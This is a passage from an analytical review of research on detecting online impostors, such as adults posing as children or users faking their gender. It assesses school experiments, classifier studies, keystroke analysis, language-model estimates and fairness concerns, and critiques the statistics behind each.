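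The wording of the request also affected the results. When Lee told the models, truthfully, that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Lee suggests that the model may have treated a description of the setting as information about the writers, but the experiment did not test this. A reminder that people adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84% but did not help the weakest models. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes on the grounds that an anonymous sample can't reliably reveal age or gender. That answer is defensible, but it would leave a screening system without an estimate.

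These swings matter because an operator would naturally tell a model where the messages came from. The software around a model can also cause errors. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and Casal, 2026), a fault in a software library garbled test recordings of children under 13 without warning, and one model estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties.

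Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on text in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. They built a collection of 8,328 Chinese dialogues to test whether an AI service could recognise a user under 18 from conversation alone. The 1,665 in the test set were split almost evenly between minors and adults, and none stated the user's age or stage of life directly. The adults were deliberately confusing cases, such as university students and people preparing for professional exams.

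Their system told a language model to collect evidence from the whole conversation and check whom each clue was about, so that a mother mentioning her son's homework or a man remembering his schooldays would not be counted as a child. The model had to support its answer with short quotations from the dialogue. When there was too little evidence, the system classified the user as an adult. This approach raised the F-score for minors by 6.4 percentage points compared with simply asking the same family of model for an answer.

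The gain is useful, but the dialogues were synthetic. Software generated them from anonymised requests for help and from the topics of school textbooks and adult courses, so the result may not carry over to real teenagers, who wander off the subject and don't explain themselves. The default of labelling doubtful users as adults would also need to change in a system that looks for false child profiles. Otherwise the system would treat a lack of evidence as a mismatch, and a child who wrote only "ok" and "lol" could be flagged as an impostor.

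Details about people's lives are also easier to fake than spelling habits. An adult posing as a child has a reason to mention homework, strict parents or a bedtime. A language model that estimates honest users' ages well could therefore be easier to deceive than the cruder classifiers trained on Netlog.

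## Experiments with adults posing as children

Adults posing as children can fool people by mentioning homework and strict parents. In school experiments in the north of England around 2010, most pupils who chatted with an adult posing as a child thought they were talking to another teenager. The experiments were part of Isis, a Lancaster University research project that was also developing software to detect such impostors. Peersman later ran a similar role-play and tested two classifiers on it. One identified every adult, while the other did little better than guessing.

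The adults in both projects were trying to pass as children, which makes these tests more realistic than the Netlog tests. But the adults were volunteers, not offenders, and Peersman's study included only 24 of them.

### What pupils believed about hidden partners

*Forensics Software for Detecting Online Paedophile Activity* (Walkerdine, Greenwood and colleagues, 2009) described the plan for Isis. The researchers' statistical methods could already distinguish men's speech from women's, and speakers over 35 from younger ones. They intended to do the same for children and adults, and "by extension" to detect adults masquerading as children. That last step doesn't automatically follow, because an adult may write differently while posing as a thirteen-year-old. To test it, the researchers needed adults to pose as children.

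In *Balancing Autonomy Rights and Protection*, Ost describes a 2010 session at a high school in Cumbria, with pupils aged roughly 11 to 18. Each pupil chatted with two hidden partners in another room, one after the other, for fifteen minutes each. Either partner could be an adult or a child. A sheet of paper described a problem the partner had, such as a part-time job that left too little time for revision, but pupils could talk about anything they liked. Beforehand, the researchers told them in broad terms that the activity was about how people chat online and would contribute to a project on online safety, including technology to help work out who they were talking to. Afterwards, the pupils filled in a form about who they thought their partners were.

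Pupils whose partner was an adult posing as a child recognised the adult 18% of the time. According to The Engineer's *Language analysis tool to ascertain age and gender*, 350 pupils took part. Girls did slightly better than boys, at 22% against 16%, and even 17-year-olds had trouble recognising the adults.

The 18% alone doesn't show whether the pupils had any skill, because neither Ost nor The Engineer reports how often they mistook a real child for an adult. If they did so 18% of the time, their guesses contained no information, but if they did so only 2% of the time, a pupil's rare suspicion would be worth taking seriously.

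In *Can you spot a stranger on the net?*, May-Chahal reports results from two schools where teachers posed as children. Pupils got 16% of 743 guesses right, and the share rose from 10% among the youngest to 22% in year 11 (ages 15 to 16). They guessed gender correctly in 10% of 260 attempts.

These figures are puzzling, since random guessing would get the gender right about half the time. According to Lancaster University's *Child Protection in a Digital World*, half the hidden partners were real children, so a pupil who always answered "child" would also have been right about half the time. May-Chahal's percentages presumably measure something narrower, such as guesses about adults only or guesses of an exact age. The 18% from Cumbria is easier to interpret.

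Many pupils said they trusted a stranger whose worries, such as falling out with friends, matched their own or what they believed about people their age. Others relied on slang or on practical signs of youth, such as needing a lift because the stranger was too young to drive. An adult who works with teenagers could imitate all of these. Awais Rashid, who led the research, told The Engineer that the pupils' strategies also misled them, and that some had relied only on whether the stranger claimed to be a child.

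May-Chahal, Mason and colleagues (2014) found in *Safeguarding cyborg childhoods* that children judge identity online much as they do offline, although offline they can see a stranger's face.

Pupils who suspected an adult usually did so because the stranger seemed overfriendly or rehearsed. Pupils might have been more suspicious at home. The school had arranged these chats and a teacher or researcher was in the room, so they had good reason to assume that their partner was harmless.

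### Forty-seven out of fifty

The Isis software reportedly did much better than the pupils. The Engineer reported that in 47 of 50 cases it correctly identified whether a child or an adult had written a chat, even when the adult was pretending to be a child. Ost gives the same proportion, 94%, but describes it as the software's accuracy when adults posed as children.

The meaning of the 94% depends on which description is right. If all 50 cases were adults posing as children, then 94% is the recall, and a program that labelled everybody an adult would have scored 100%. If 25 were adults and 25 were children, the three errors could all be adults the software missed, or all be children it wrongly flagged, which would be 12% of the children. Neither Ost nor The Engineer gives the breakdown of the 50 cases, the amount of text in each, or the number of different people who wrote it. If a few teachers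 played many of the strangers, the software faced fewer than 50 independent tests. Even with 50 different people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

Ost also doesn't say whether the researchers kept the training and test data separate, though they may well have. Ost explains that the project wanted the school's chats partly to train the software. If some of the same people's messages were also in the test, the score would be too high.

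Comparing the software's 94% with the pupils' 18% also exaggerates the software's advantage. Its developers had built it to choose between "adult" and "child". The pupils knew that the project was about online safety, but not that the session would test whether they could spot an adult. A comparison with trained moderators who knew what to look for would have been fairer.

According to Ost, the researchers told pupils and parents little about how the software worked, partly because they feared that disclosure would make it less useful for protecting children. That is a reasonable concern about a covert police tool, but the secrecy makes the tool hard for outsiders to check. The researchers could have published the number of children among the 50 cases without revealing how the software worked.

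The project soon moved beyond schools. *Who am I?* (Rashid, Baron and colleagues, 2013) presented the Isis toolkit as a way to help investigate criminals who hide behind several online personas, a broader problem than estimating age. According to Lancaster University, the Kent, Lancashire and Merseyside police tried it between 2010 and 2012, and the Metropolitan Police in London followed in 2013. Participants agreed that it worked accurately on real data and saved a lot of reading. Canada's federal police licensed it. Lancaster University wrote this account to show the impact of its research. The officers' approval is better evidence that the toolkit saved time than that its age estimates were right.

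A company that grew out of the project also released Child Defence, a phone app that let children check the age of people who were messaging them. Lancaster University reported more than 1,000 downloads. This use is riskier than helping the police. Walkerdine and colleagues had stressed that they wanted to support people who had too much data to read, not to automate their work. With the app, no investigator checks the estimate before the child sees it. Even if the software did recognise 94% of impostors, it would wrongly identify the other 6% as children, and a child might trust them more than if there had been no app.

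In 2025, three researchers from these projects, Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman, wrote in *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful* that nobody had ever independently and publicly evaluated industry's automated tools for online child protection. They were writing mainly about scanning encrypted messages for abuse images, but their criticism applies equally to commercial tools that estimate age.

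### Twenty-four adults and twenty-four adolescents

Peersman published a full count of errors for the role-play, which consisted of 24 live 20-minute chats, each between one adult and one adolescent aged 12 to 14. The adolescents thought they were testing a new chat room with someone from outside their school, and Peersman told them that the researchers didn't know this person.

From another location, the adults posed as boys or girls aged 12 to 15 and tried to obtain personal information such as a full name, school or phone number. They believed the study was about how guarded children are and whether children can spot an impostor. Peersman did not tell either group about the interest in language, so that knowing about it would not affect how they wrote.

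Peersman chose adults who would be hard to detect, either because they knew youth culture or because they were used to questioning people. Ten were secondary school teachers, four were educators and two were police officers. The rest included a psychologist, a retired sports coach and three linguists.

After the chats, Peersman asked the adolescents whether their partner was younger than 16, between 16 and 25, or older. All 24 answered "younger than 16". Within 20 minutes, 17 had named their school, nine had given their first name and surname, and three had agreed to meet at a nearby shopping centre. The exercise was supervised, so those three might not have gone to a real meeting.

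If the adolescents had matched the Cumbrian rate of 18%, about four of them would have recognised an adult. They may have done worse because they were younger than many of the Cumbrian pupils, or because the impostors Peersman picked were so capable.

Peersman then analyzed the chats using both methods from the fifteen-message Netlog test. The user-level classifier pools a person's messages, while the message-level classifier scores each message separately and combines the scores.

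| Classifier | Adults flagged as adult (of 24) | Children flagged as adult (of 24) |
|---|---:|---:|
| User-level | 14 | 13 |
| Message-level | 24 | 9 |

The user-level classifier flagged children almost as often as adults, so it was useless here. The message-level classifier caught every adult but also flagged more than a third of the children.

In the text of the thesis, Peersman gives 15 false positives for the message-level classifier, but in the table 15 is the number of children it correctly did not flag. The correct number of false positives is 9, because the reported precision of 72.7% equals 24 / (24 + 9), while 15 false positives would give 61.5%. Later in the chapter, Peersman also gives 72.7% as the F-score, which is actually 84.2%.

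### Why many weak judgements can beat one

The message-level classifier recognised only 236 of the adults' 706 messages, about a third, as written by an adult. It still identified all 24 adults, because it could classify a person as an adult without classifying most of their messages that way.

Pooling lets the childish messages outweigh the few that look adult, much as averaging did in the earlier example of an invented fifteen-message account. When each message keeps its own score, a second classifier can learn that even a few clearly adult messages are unusual for a child.

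A simplified calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a system flags anyone with at least three adult-looking messages out of fifteen. If each message looks adult with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ − 15*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁴ − 105*p*²(1 − *p*)¹³.

The three terms after the 1 are the chances of getting exactly none, one or two such messages. An adult who gives himself away in a third of his messages has a 92% chance of being flagged, but would have only a 9% chance under a rule that required a majority of adult-looking messages. For a child, the single-message Netlog test implies a *p* of about 0.08, which gives an 11% chance of being flagged.

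This also explains why the two methods scored almost the same on Netlog. Adults who aren't pretending write like adults most of the time, so pooling their messages does little harm. Pooling becomes a problem when some of a person's messages read like an adult's and others like a child's.

This result matched Peersman's hypothesis that adults who know how young people write can imitate the style well enough to deceive a child, but that their own habits still show in some messages. The evidence would be stronger if Peersman had also reported how many of the children's messages looked adult. If close to a third of them did, those 236 messages revealed very little about the writers' age.

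### A chat room the classifiers had not seen

The children's results make the experiment harder to interpret. The message-level classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of children on Netlog but 37.5% in the chat room. For the user-level classifier, the share rose from about 2% to 54%. These children weren't pretending to be anyone else, so deception can't explain the increase.

The change of setting probably explains this. The classifiers were trained on public social network posts but had to judge live chat. The adults' messages averaged about five tokens, less than half the length of a typical Netlog post, and the children's were probably short too. A small change in each message can have a large effect on the final decision. In the simplified calculation, raising a child's *p* from 0.08 to 0.15 increases the share of children flagged from 11% to 40%.

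The adults faced the same change of setting and were also imitating children. Because no adults chatted as themselves, the experiment can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the imitation. Peersman attributes the user-level classifier's failure to successful imitation. That may be partly right, but a classifier that flags 54% of real children would probably have done badly in this chat room even if the adults hadn't been pretending.

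Peersman built the message-level system for exactly fifteen messages per person, but the volunteers wrote between 11 and 77 each, and four wrote fewer than fifteen. The thesis does not explain how the system handled these different numbers of messages.

With so few people, the percentages are very imprecise. Catching all 24 adults is compatible with a true recall as low as about 86%, and the share of children wrongly flagged could be from about 19% to 59%. Because half the participants were adults, the 72.7% precision doesn't show how precise the method would be on a platform where adults posing as children are much rarer.

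The comparison between the two classifiers is more reliable, because both were tested on the same people. The message-level classifier caught all ten adults that the other missed, as well as every adult that the other caught. If the methods were equally good, ten differences in a row would all favour the same one only about once in 500 tries. The message-level classifier also mislabelled fewer children as adults, so its advantage did not come simply from labelling more people as adults. Twenty-four volunteers are enough to show that scoring messages separately worked better in this chat room, but too few to estimate how many impostors it would catch elsewhere.

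### Whether pretending has its own style

Another approach is to look for signs of pretending instead of signs of adulthood. Peersman reviews earlier experiments on longer, more formal texts, in which people disguised their style or imitated another author. With forty possible authors, the precision of authorship attribution fell from more than 80% to less than 10% when writers hid their style. Yet in one analysis of the same collection, a program correctly identified five of six deceptive texts and 22 of 28 honest ones. This is encouraging but slight evidence, since the program labelled more honest texts as deceptive (six) than it caught deceptive ones (five).

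Ashcroft, Kaati and Meyer at Uppsala University applied the idea to child protection in 2015. *Machine learning to detect online grooming* (Meyer, 2015) describes a method that first sorts writers into adults and children, then tries to separate adults posing as children from the real children in the second group. Meyer found it hard to distinguish ordinary adults from children in chat logs, but could distinguish adults posing as children from real children "with a high accuracy".

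Adults who pose as children may exaggerate, and so write in a way that neither adults nor children normally do. This might give them away, though one would expect them to be harder to spot than adults who aren't trying to hide. Exaggeration would also fit the Cumbrian pupils' occasional sense that a stranger sounded rehearsed.

But the result could also come from other differences between the two sets of chats. If the false children's chats came from one website and the real children's from another, a classifier could tell them apart by topic or date without detecting any pretence. Chats by decoys would be an obvious source of false children, but decoys talk to men who want sex, so their conversations would differ from ordinary children's even if a child had written them. Meyer's abstract gives neither the source of the false children's chats nor the exact accuracy. The result is therefore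 promising, but it is weaker evidence than Peersman's smaller study, which reports its errors.

A two-step system also gives every child two chances of a false alarm. Suppose the first step catches 60% of the adults posing as children, and the second catches 80% of those who remain. Together they catch

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92,

or 92%. If each step also wrongly flags 10% of the children it examines, the combined false-positive rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. These rates are invented, but a second step always adds some false alarms unless it makes no mistakes about children at all.

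### Taking over a real person's identity

Police officers sometimes have to pose as a particular child. When UK police discover that someone is grooming a child online, they first move the child to safety. An authorised officer can then continue the conversation in the child's name to identify and arrest the offender. Officers may also take over an arrested offender's identity to investigate the people he was in contact with.

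In *Assuming Identities Online*, Grant and MacLeod, two forensic linguists at Aston University, explain why they used experiments to help officers impersonate people online. They had volunteers chat by instant message, then had someone else take over from one of them. They wanted to know what an impersonator needs to learn about a person's language, and how accurately and confidently the other participant would notice the switch. The article argues for the method and does not discuss detection rates.

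An officer who takes over a child's conversation has a harder task than the adults in the Isis and Peersman experiments, who could invent any child they liked and whose partners had no earlier messages to compare. The officer has to write like one specific child, to someone who may have been chatting with that child for weeks. Detecting such a switch would be a task for authorship verification rather than age profiling.

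Grant and MacLeod also argue that author profiling wrongly treats age and gender as fixed categories that correspond to fixed ways of writing. They regard identity as something people perform in a particular conversation, using whatever language they know. The popular stereotype of how teenage girls write is much cruder than their actual writing. An impostor who relies on the stereotype may still convince a stranger who shares it, which is roughly what happened to the pupils who trusted slang and talk of friendships as clues.

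But Grant and MacLeod don't think people can perform any identity they like. A person can't use a variety of language they have never learned, and injury or illness can limit them further. This offers another explanation for the adult-looking messages in Peersman's chats. The volunteers may simply not have known enough about how thirteen-year-olds write, rather than having a personal style they couldn't change. If so, the clues could differ from one adult to another, and an adult who spends every day with teenagers may leave fewer of them.

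Many linguists would object to all of these experiments because they prefer language that people produced for their own purposes. An artificial task may destroy the subtleties of how people present themselves. Grant and MacLeod answer that real grooming conversations are scarce and hard to work with, and that some questions require an experiment. They had access to real cases through the police, but an investigator can't swap the participants in a real conversation and then ask the offender what made him suspicious. Researchers who run an experiment also know for certain who wrote each message.

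Using volunteers is defensible, but they may not be typical of offenders. Peersman's adults had 20 minutes and no practice, whereas an offender may have kept up the same false identity for months. The instruction to collect personal information may also have made the volunteers more direct than a patient offender. But most offenders probably know less about how thirteen-year-olds write than a secondary school teacher does. The volunteers could therefore have been easier or harder to catch than real offenders, and testing more teachers would not show which.

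## Detecting false gender, and the dispute over inferring gender

Research on people who pretend to be another gender is older than the school experiments, which tested whether adults could pass as children. Most of it involves adults, many of whom pretended for fun. It suggests people are poor at spotting the pretence. Software scores better, but mainly on users who weren't known to be pretending.

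### Men posing as women in an online game

*Assessing Gender Authenticity in Computer-Mediated Language Use* (Herring and Martinson, 2004) studied the Turing Game, a free chat program that researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology released in 1999. In some games every contestant claimed to be a woman, though some were men, and in others they all claimed to be men. The other players questioned the contestants and rated each from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (convincing). The rules required contestants to reveal their real gender afterwards, and the study relied on what they said.

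The logs covered 39 games with 73 contestants, 35 men and 38 women. Many of the questions relied on gender stereotypes, such as one about the normal gap of a spark plug and another about which type of birth control was most pleasant. Contestants also gave stereotyped answers. In the male games, 69% of answers were stereotypically male, whether a man or a woman gave them.

Stereotypes influenced the judges in those games. The top-rated contestants gave stereotypically male answers 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. Judges also tended to favour supposed men who wrote short messages, although the real men wrote longer messages than the women posing as men. Across both kinds of game, the judges' ratings were wrong about the gender of 53% of the 47 contestants in this calculation, which is no better than chance. The judges knew that some contestants were lying, whereas a child chatting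 with a new friend usually has no such warning.

Herring and Martinson also concluded that contestants' style revealed their real gender. They counted features such as hedges, apologies and emoticons as female, and insults, commands and swearing as male. Men also wrote longer messages on average, but nearly all of the difference came from the male games. In the female games, which are closer to the case of a man who grooms a child while posing as a girl, the men's style hardly differed from the women's.

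| In games where everyone claimed to be female | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average message length, in words | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| Share of counted style features that were "male" | 30% | 33% |
| Stereotypically female answers | 60% | 57% |
| Stereotypically male answers | 27% | 16% |
| Neutral answers | 13% | 27% |
| Average rating, from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The clearest difference is in content: the men gave fewer neutral answers than the women, perhaps because a woman who talks about her favourite film doesn't feel she has to prove she is a woman. But only about 16 men gave these answers, and a few of them could account for the gap. The judges rated the men slightly more convincing as women than the women themselves, though this may be due to chance.

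Herring and Martinson explain the judges' errors by how much effort each cue takes to fake. Choosing a nickname or mentioning shopping takes no effort, but imitating another group's use of pronouns and hedges takes constant attention. Pronouns and hedges should therefore be more reliable evidence, but judges overlook them in a fast chat. The same reasoning supports using software, which can count every pronoun. The theory is sensible, though the figures from the female games give it little support.

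An earlier experiment with emails, which Herring and Martinson review, supports it better. Hills (2000) asked pairs of strangers of the same sex to persuade each other that they were the other gender, without stating it or mentioning a boyfriend or girlfriend. The writers thought they had done well. But on a scale from 1 (definitely female) to 7 (definitely male), the men posing as women scored 3.80 and the women posing as men scored 4.33, both close to the midpoint of 4. The disguises raised doubts about the writers' gender but weren't very convincing. Hills attributed this to the writers changing what they talked about but keeping their usual style.

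### Players, avatars and ordinary pretence

People played 2,212 Turing Games in the first year, and 973 of them were about gender, so many people evidently enjoy this kind of pretence. *Fake it till you make it* (Magdy, Elkhatib and colleagues, 2017) cites studies that found gender swapping common in online gaming too. Players' reasons included curiosity, a belief that the other gender gets better treatment, and the hope of an advantage in the game.

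None of these reasons suggests grooming. A man who plays a female elf hasn't claimed to be a woman, but software that compares his chat with his avatar would find a mismatch. A gaming platform would have to separate what players say about themselves from what they say about their characters, and players sometimes mix the two.

Sustained pretence in ordinary chat may be less common. Pavel Curtis, who created the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO, observed that some users took a name of the other gender but rarely kept up the matching behaviour because it was a strain. In a sample from six chat rooms, Herring found that attempts to pass as another gender made up less than 5% of the behaviours that signalled gender. These observations date from the 1990s and describe people with little to gain from pretending. An offender who expects money or sexual images has a stronger reason to persist.

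### Looking for catfish on an adult site

Magdy and colleagues tried to measure how many profiles on Pornhub, a pornography site with social networking features, belonged to "catfish", people who create false profiles to deceive others. They collected 99,727 public profiles, of which 5,484 were verified. The site's staff verified users by checking a photo they had sent of themselves with a message linking them to the account.

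The photo makes it harder to claim a false gender. It is weaker evidence of age, since a picture can't show whether somebody is 27 or 31. The researchers had nothing better to go on, so they treated the verified users' stated ages as true.

They trained a support vector machine on 1,119 verified users (820 men and 299 women) who had each written at least ten comments. Some features came from the comments, including the words used, the share of informal language, and how often a user repeated the same comment. Others came from the user's profile and contacts, including relationship status, sexual interests, videos watched, number of friends, and the proportion of men and women among those friends.

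| Features | Accuracy | Women correctly identified | Men correctly identified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comments | 85.9% | 54.2% | 97.4% |
| Profile and contacts | 88.7% | 70.2% | 95.4% |
| Both | 92.0% | 76.9% | 97.6% |

The classifier did better than always answering "male", which would have scored 73%. For detecting false female profiles, though, the important figure is the share of real women wrongly flagged as male. This was 46% using comments alone and 23% using all the features.

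The features that helped most are the least reliable for detecting false gender. Female profiles on the site attracted about twice as many friends as male ones. A man with a convincing female profile would attract more friends too, so his contacts would make him look like a woman. Magdy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these features partly reflect how other users react to the stated gender, and say that nobody should rely on them alone. The 92% applies to verified users and may therefore be much too high for catfish.

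The researchers then applied the models to 11,182 unverified accounts. The models classified 25% as lying about their gender and 38% as lying about their age.

The 38% figure for false ages could be entirely model error. A user counted as a liar if the model's estimate differed from the stated age by more than 5.6 years, which was its average error on verified users. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 42% of honest users would be counted as liars.

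The gender figure is harder to dismiss, because the classifier was wrong about only 8% of verified users. If that error rate held for unverified users, some of the 25% were lying about their gender. But unverified users may write and behave differently, and the later darknet study showed how much accuracy a classifier can lose on a new group.

The breakdown by gender adds to the doubts. Magdy and colleagues report that 35.1% of male accounts and 60.7% of female accounts were catfish, and conclude that women were more likely to pretend to be men. These can't both be rates of gender deception, because the overall rate of 25% is lower than either. They also explain that "male" and "female" mean the gender stated on the profile. A female profile with a false gender would then belong to a man, so the figures would suggest the reverse of their conclusion.

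Magdy and colleagues found a possible motive for men who pose as women. Accounts listed as female but classified as male had 314 friends on average, compared with 195 for apparently honest men. But the same gap would appear if the classifier had mislabelled real women, because female profiles attract more friends. The researchers repeatedly call their results preliminary and rightly say that a flag should lead only to further vetting. The study can't establish how many people on the site lied about their gender.

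Alowibdi and colleagues developed another method, for Twitter, that looked for contradictions within a profile. According to *Social Media Identity Deception Detection* (2021), the method scored how male or female the first name, username and page layout colours were, then combined the scores. The survey points out that users can make up all three. An offender who chooses a girl's name can also choose matching colours. An honest girl with a boyish username might also look suspicious.

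### Typing rhythm

An impostor who chooses words carefully may not think to change how they type. Keystroke dynamics measures typing rhythm, such as how long a writer holds down a key and how long they take to reach the next one. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tried to use it against grooming.

*Online Grooming Detection on Social Media Platforms* (2023), a doctoral thesis, includes a 2019 experiment by Li, Rezaee Borj, Bergeron and Bours. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on romance fraud, reports that six measures of typing rhythm predicted gender with 72% accuracy from a 15-minute chat. Four measures of style reached 64%, as did the combined scores, so adding style to typing rhythm lowered accuracy.

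This was a weak test of style because only two of the four measures, average word length and average message length, describe the text itself. The other two, thinking time and the share of keystrokes used for deletion, describe how a person types. The Netlog classifiers, by contrast, used thousands of text features.

The typing result also has practical limits. The researchers had to install a keylogger, a program that records every key press, because ordinary chat software doesn't record or send this information. A platform could build this into its own app, but predictive text and swiping on phones would change the typing rhythm.

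Tsimperidis, Arampatzis and Karakos reported a much higher figure. According to *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey of the field, the best of their five methods identified gender with 95.6% accuracy using 350 features. Typing speed alone was useless, because men and women typed at almost the same speed. Biometric Update's *Researchers develop accurate gender identification technique with keystroke dynamics* reports that the keystroke recordings came from 75 people's daily computer use over ten months.

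Seventy-five people is a very small sample for a method that starts with more than 10,000 possible features. With so few people, some features will separate the men from the women by accident. *Language-independent gender identification through keystroke analysis*, an earlier study that also had few participants, put the chance of success at about 70%. That figure is close to the NTNU result and is probably a better guide to what a short chat could reveal.

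Plank, of the IT University of Copenhagen, compared typing rhythm with the text itself. Typing rhythm was much better for recognising individual writers. For predicting age and gender, combining the two worked best, and the text appeared to reveal more than the rhythm. So typing rhythm may be more useful for noticing that a different person has taken over an account than for checking whether its owner is a girl.

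A system may also be able to detect the lie instead of the gender. Monaro, Galante and colleagues (2018), in *Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics*, asked people with real or fake identities to type answers to questions, some of them unexpected. Typing patterns separated liars from truth-tellers with about 95% accuracy. Unexpected questions may help because a man posing as a 14-year-old girl will have prepared a birthday but may have to work out which year she started school.

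This approach has an advantage in the dispute over gender, because it doesn't assume that women write or type in a particular way. But somebody has to ask the questions. A police officer who has taken over a victim's account could do that, while a program that only scans conversations would have to rely on whatever the child happened to ask.

### Language models that can write in a gendered style

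The theory that style is hard to fake assumes that people write their own messages. Language models weaken that assumption. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) instructed three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5, to chat in one of seven styles ranging from "very masculine" to "very feminine". In October 2026, 1,060 American adults, who knew they were talking to software, each had five three-minute chats with one of the models and rated its gender on the same scale.

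The ratings moved in the intended direction, although readers found the extreme versions less extreme than the instructions implied. Following the feminine prompts, the models wrote longer replies with words such as "aww" and "sweetie", while their replies to the masculine prompts were brief and direct. A model told to be neither came across as slightly masculine, averaging 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine).

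The experiment shows that a minimal instruction is enough to change the gender readers perceive. It wasn't a test of deception, and no human writer had a gender to hide. An offender could use a model to rewrite his messages, which would remove some of the habits a classifier depends on, but the experiment didn't test whether the result would fool a classifier.

Participants' explanations also show how unreliable a human check can be. One person rated a "very feminine" model as slightly masculine because its messages showed knowledge of mixed martial arts, like those of "my husband or brother". Another treated football as a masculine cue, then remembered that she, a woman, had watched a game the day before. Others were reluctant to rely on stereotypes at all. When the prompts were masculine, participants found conversations about sport more masculine than conversations about relationships,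 so the subject alone can shift a reader's judgement.

### People who write unlike the average

Gender classifiers learn real average differences between people labelled male and people labelled female. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) found that when software for identifying a text's author misattributed a woman's text, it was more likely to pick another woman than a man. The objection to gender inference is that an average describes many individuals badly, and that the errors affect some kinds of people more than others.

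For *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012), Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen collected 9.2 million tweets from 14,464 American users. They assigned each user a gender from their first name, using official records of how many men and women had that name. A classifier that counted the 10,000 most common words and symbols correctly predicted the assigned gender of 88% of users. Women used more emoticons, stretched words and abbreviations such as "lol", while men used more numbers, swear words and names of teams and products.

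The researchers then had a program group users by vocabulary, without information about gender. Most groups were strongly skewed towards one gender, but their language varied, and some reversed the overall differences between women and men. Women overall used slightly fewer dictionary words than men, but the group with the highest share of women (90%), whose typical words included "hubs" (husband) and "recipe", used more than men did. Several mostly male groups, including one that discussed software and one that discussed politics, swore less than women did overall.

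This left 1,242 men in mostly female groups and 1,052 women in mostly male ones. In the seven most female groups, nearly one person in four was a man. A classifier can score well on average while misclassifying these people, but a profile check that relied on it would wrongly flag some of their profiles as false.

The classifier's errors seem related to people's social circles rather than random. The women whose language it rated most typical of women had contacts who were 77% female, compared with 40% for the women it rated least typical. Men showed a similar pattern. If the same holds for teenagers, a check on female profiles would be more likely to wrongly flag girls who mostly talk to boys. Longer samples of their writing might only increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

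Like Grant and MacLeod, Bamman and colleagues see gender as something people perform for an audience, and they add that it can't be separated from age, race, work and interests. Researchers who start with only two categories can't discover that the categories are inadequate. But Bamman and colleagues concede that this approach "may be adequate if the goal is simply to predict gender". Their argument is stronger against general claims about how women write than against every practical use of gender prediction.

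A tool that can only answer "male" or "female" will always misclassify non-binary people. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023) tested commercial and research tools on comments by non-binary users of Reddit and Tumblr, then trained a model with "non-binary" as a third label. A third label could make statistics about a large group more representative, but it would help little with checking profiles, because the check would have to guess from a teenager's writing whether they were non-binary and treat a mismatch with their stated gender as a warning sign.

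It is less clear how often classifiers mislabel transgender people, partly because some researchers have left them out of their studies. Magdy and colleagues excluded accounts labelled "transgender", along with those of couples, companies and users who gave no gender. Herring and Martinson excluded a game because its only contestant turned out to be transsexual. A classifier may well label a trans woman with mostly female friends as female, because the Twitter data suggest that people write partly like those they talk to.

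When the software labels a trans girl male, however, it makes her honest statement about herself look like deceit. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), which concerns photographs, describes how being misgendered can lower a trans person's self-esteem and deepen their distress, and notes that people can correct another person who gets their gender wrong but can't correct the software. Users can't dispute a hidden estimate based on their text either, because they don't know about it.

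### What a reviewed estimate can justify

Supporters of profiling can reply that nobody has to treat the estimate as proof. Suppose a 13-year-old boy reports a "girl" who keeps asking for pictures, and the police can't tell whether the account belongs to a classmate or a grown man. An estimate that the writer is male would give them a reason to look further, and they could then check account records and question people before accusing anyone.

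The reply is persuasive in such a case, although the estimate adds less than it may seem to. On Netlog, van de Loo and colleagues' classifier identified 53% of males and labelled 20% of females male. A "male" result therefore multiplies the odds that a man or boy runs a female profile by

0.53 / 0.20 = 2.65.

If the police already consider a male and a female writer equally likely, a "male" result raises the probability that the writer is male from 50% to 73%. A "female" result lowers it only to 37%, so it shouldn't end the investigation. These figures assume that the writer isn't disguising their style. Once the police have good evidence that the account belongs to an adult offender, the estimate adds almost nothing, because they would already expect a man.

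Routine screening starts without a report like the boy's, so the initial probability that a profile's gender is false is much lower. If a man or boy runs one in every hundred profiles presented as female, the same result raises the probability from 1% to 2.6%, and about 37 of every 38 flagged profiles would belong to women and girls. The 1% is invented, but any plausible figure would be much lower than the starting probability in a case where a child has already complained.

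Human review doesn't fix this as easily as its supporters suggest. A detective can get evidence from outside the conversation, but a moderator usually has only the profile and the messages, and may fall back on the same stereotypes as the judges in the Turing Game. Knowing that the software has labelled the writer male could make that worse. The moderator can still judge whether the conversation looks like grooming, which is more useful and doesn't require an opinion on the writer's gender.

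Further vetting can reinforce the wrong conclusion. If a moderator asks a trans girl for an identity document and it lists her as male, it appears to support the software's result. She hasn't deceived anyone for gain, yet better software or stricter checks of that kind wouldn't clear her. The same problem can arise in a police investigation, but officers are looking for evidence of an offence and should drop the matter if they find none.

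An investigator can therefore reasonably use a gender estimate as a minor clue in a case that has other evidence. Van de Loo and colleagues' proposal to treat a gender mismatch as one cue among several is more defensible than a check that relies on gender alone. But the evidence doesn't justify reading someone's private messages merely because their writing and stated gender don't match.

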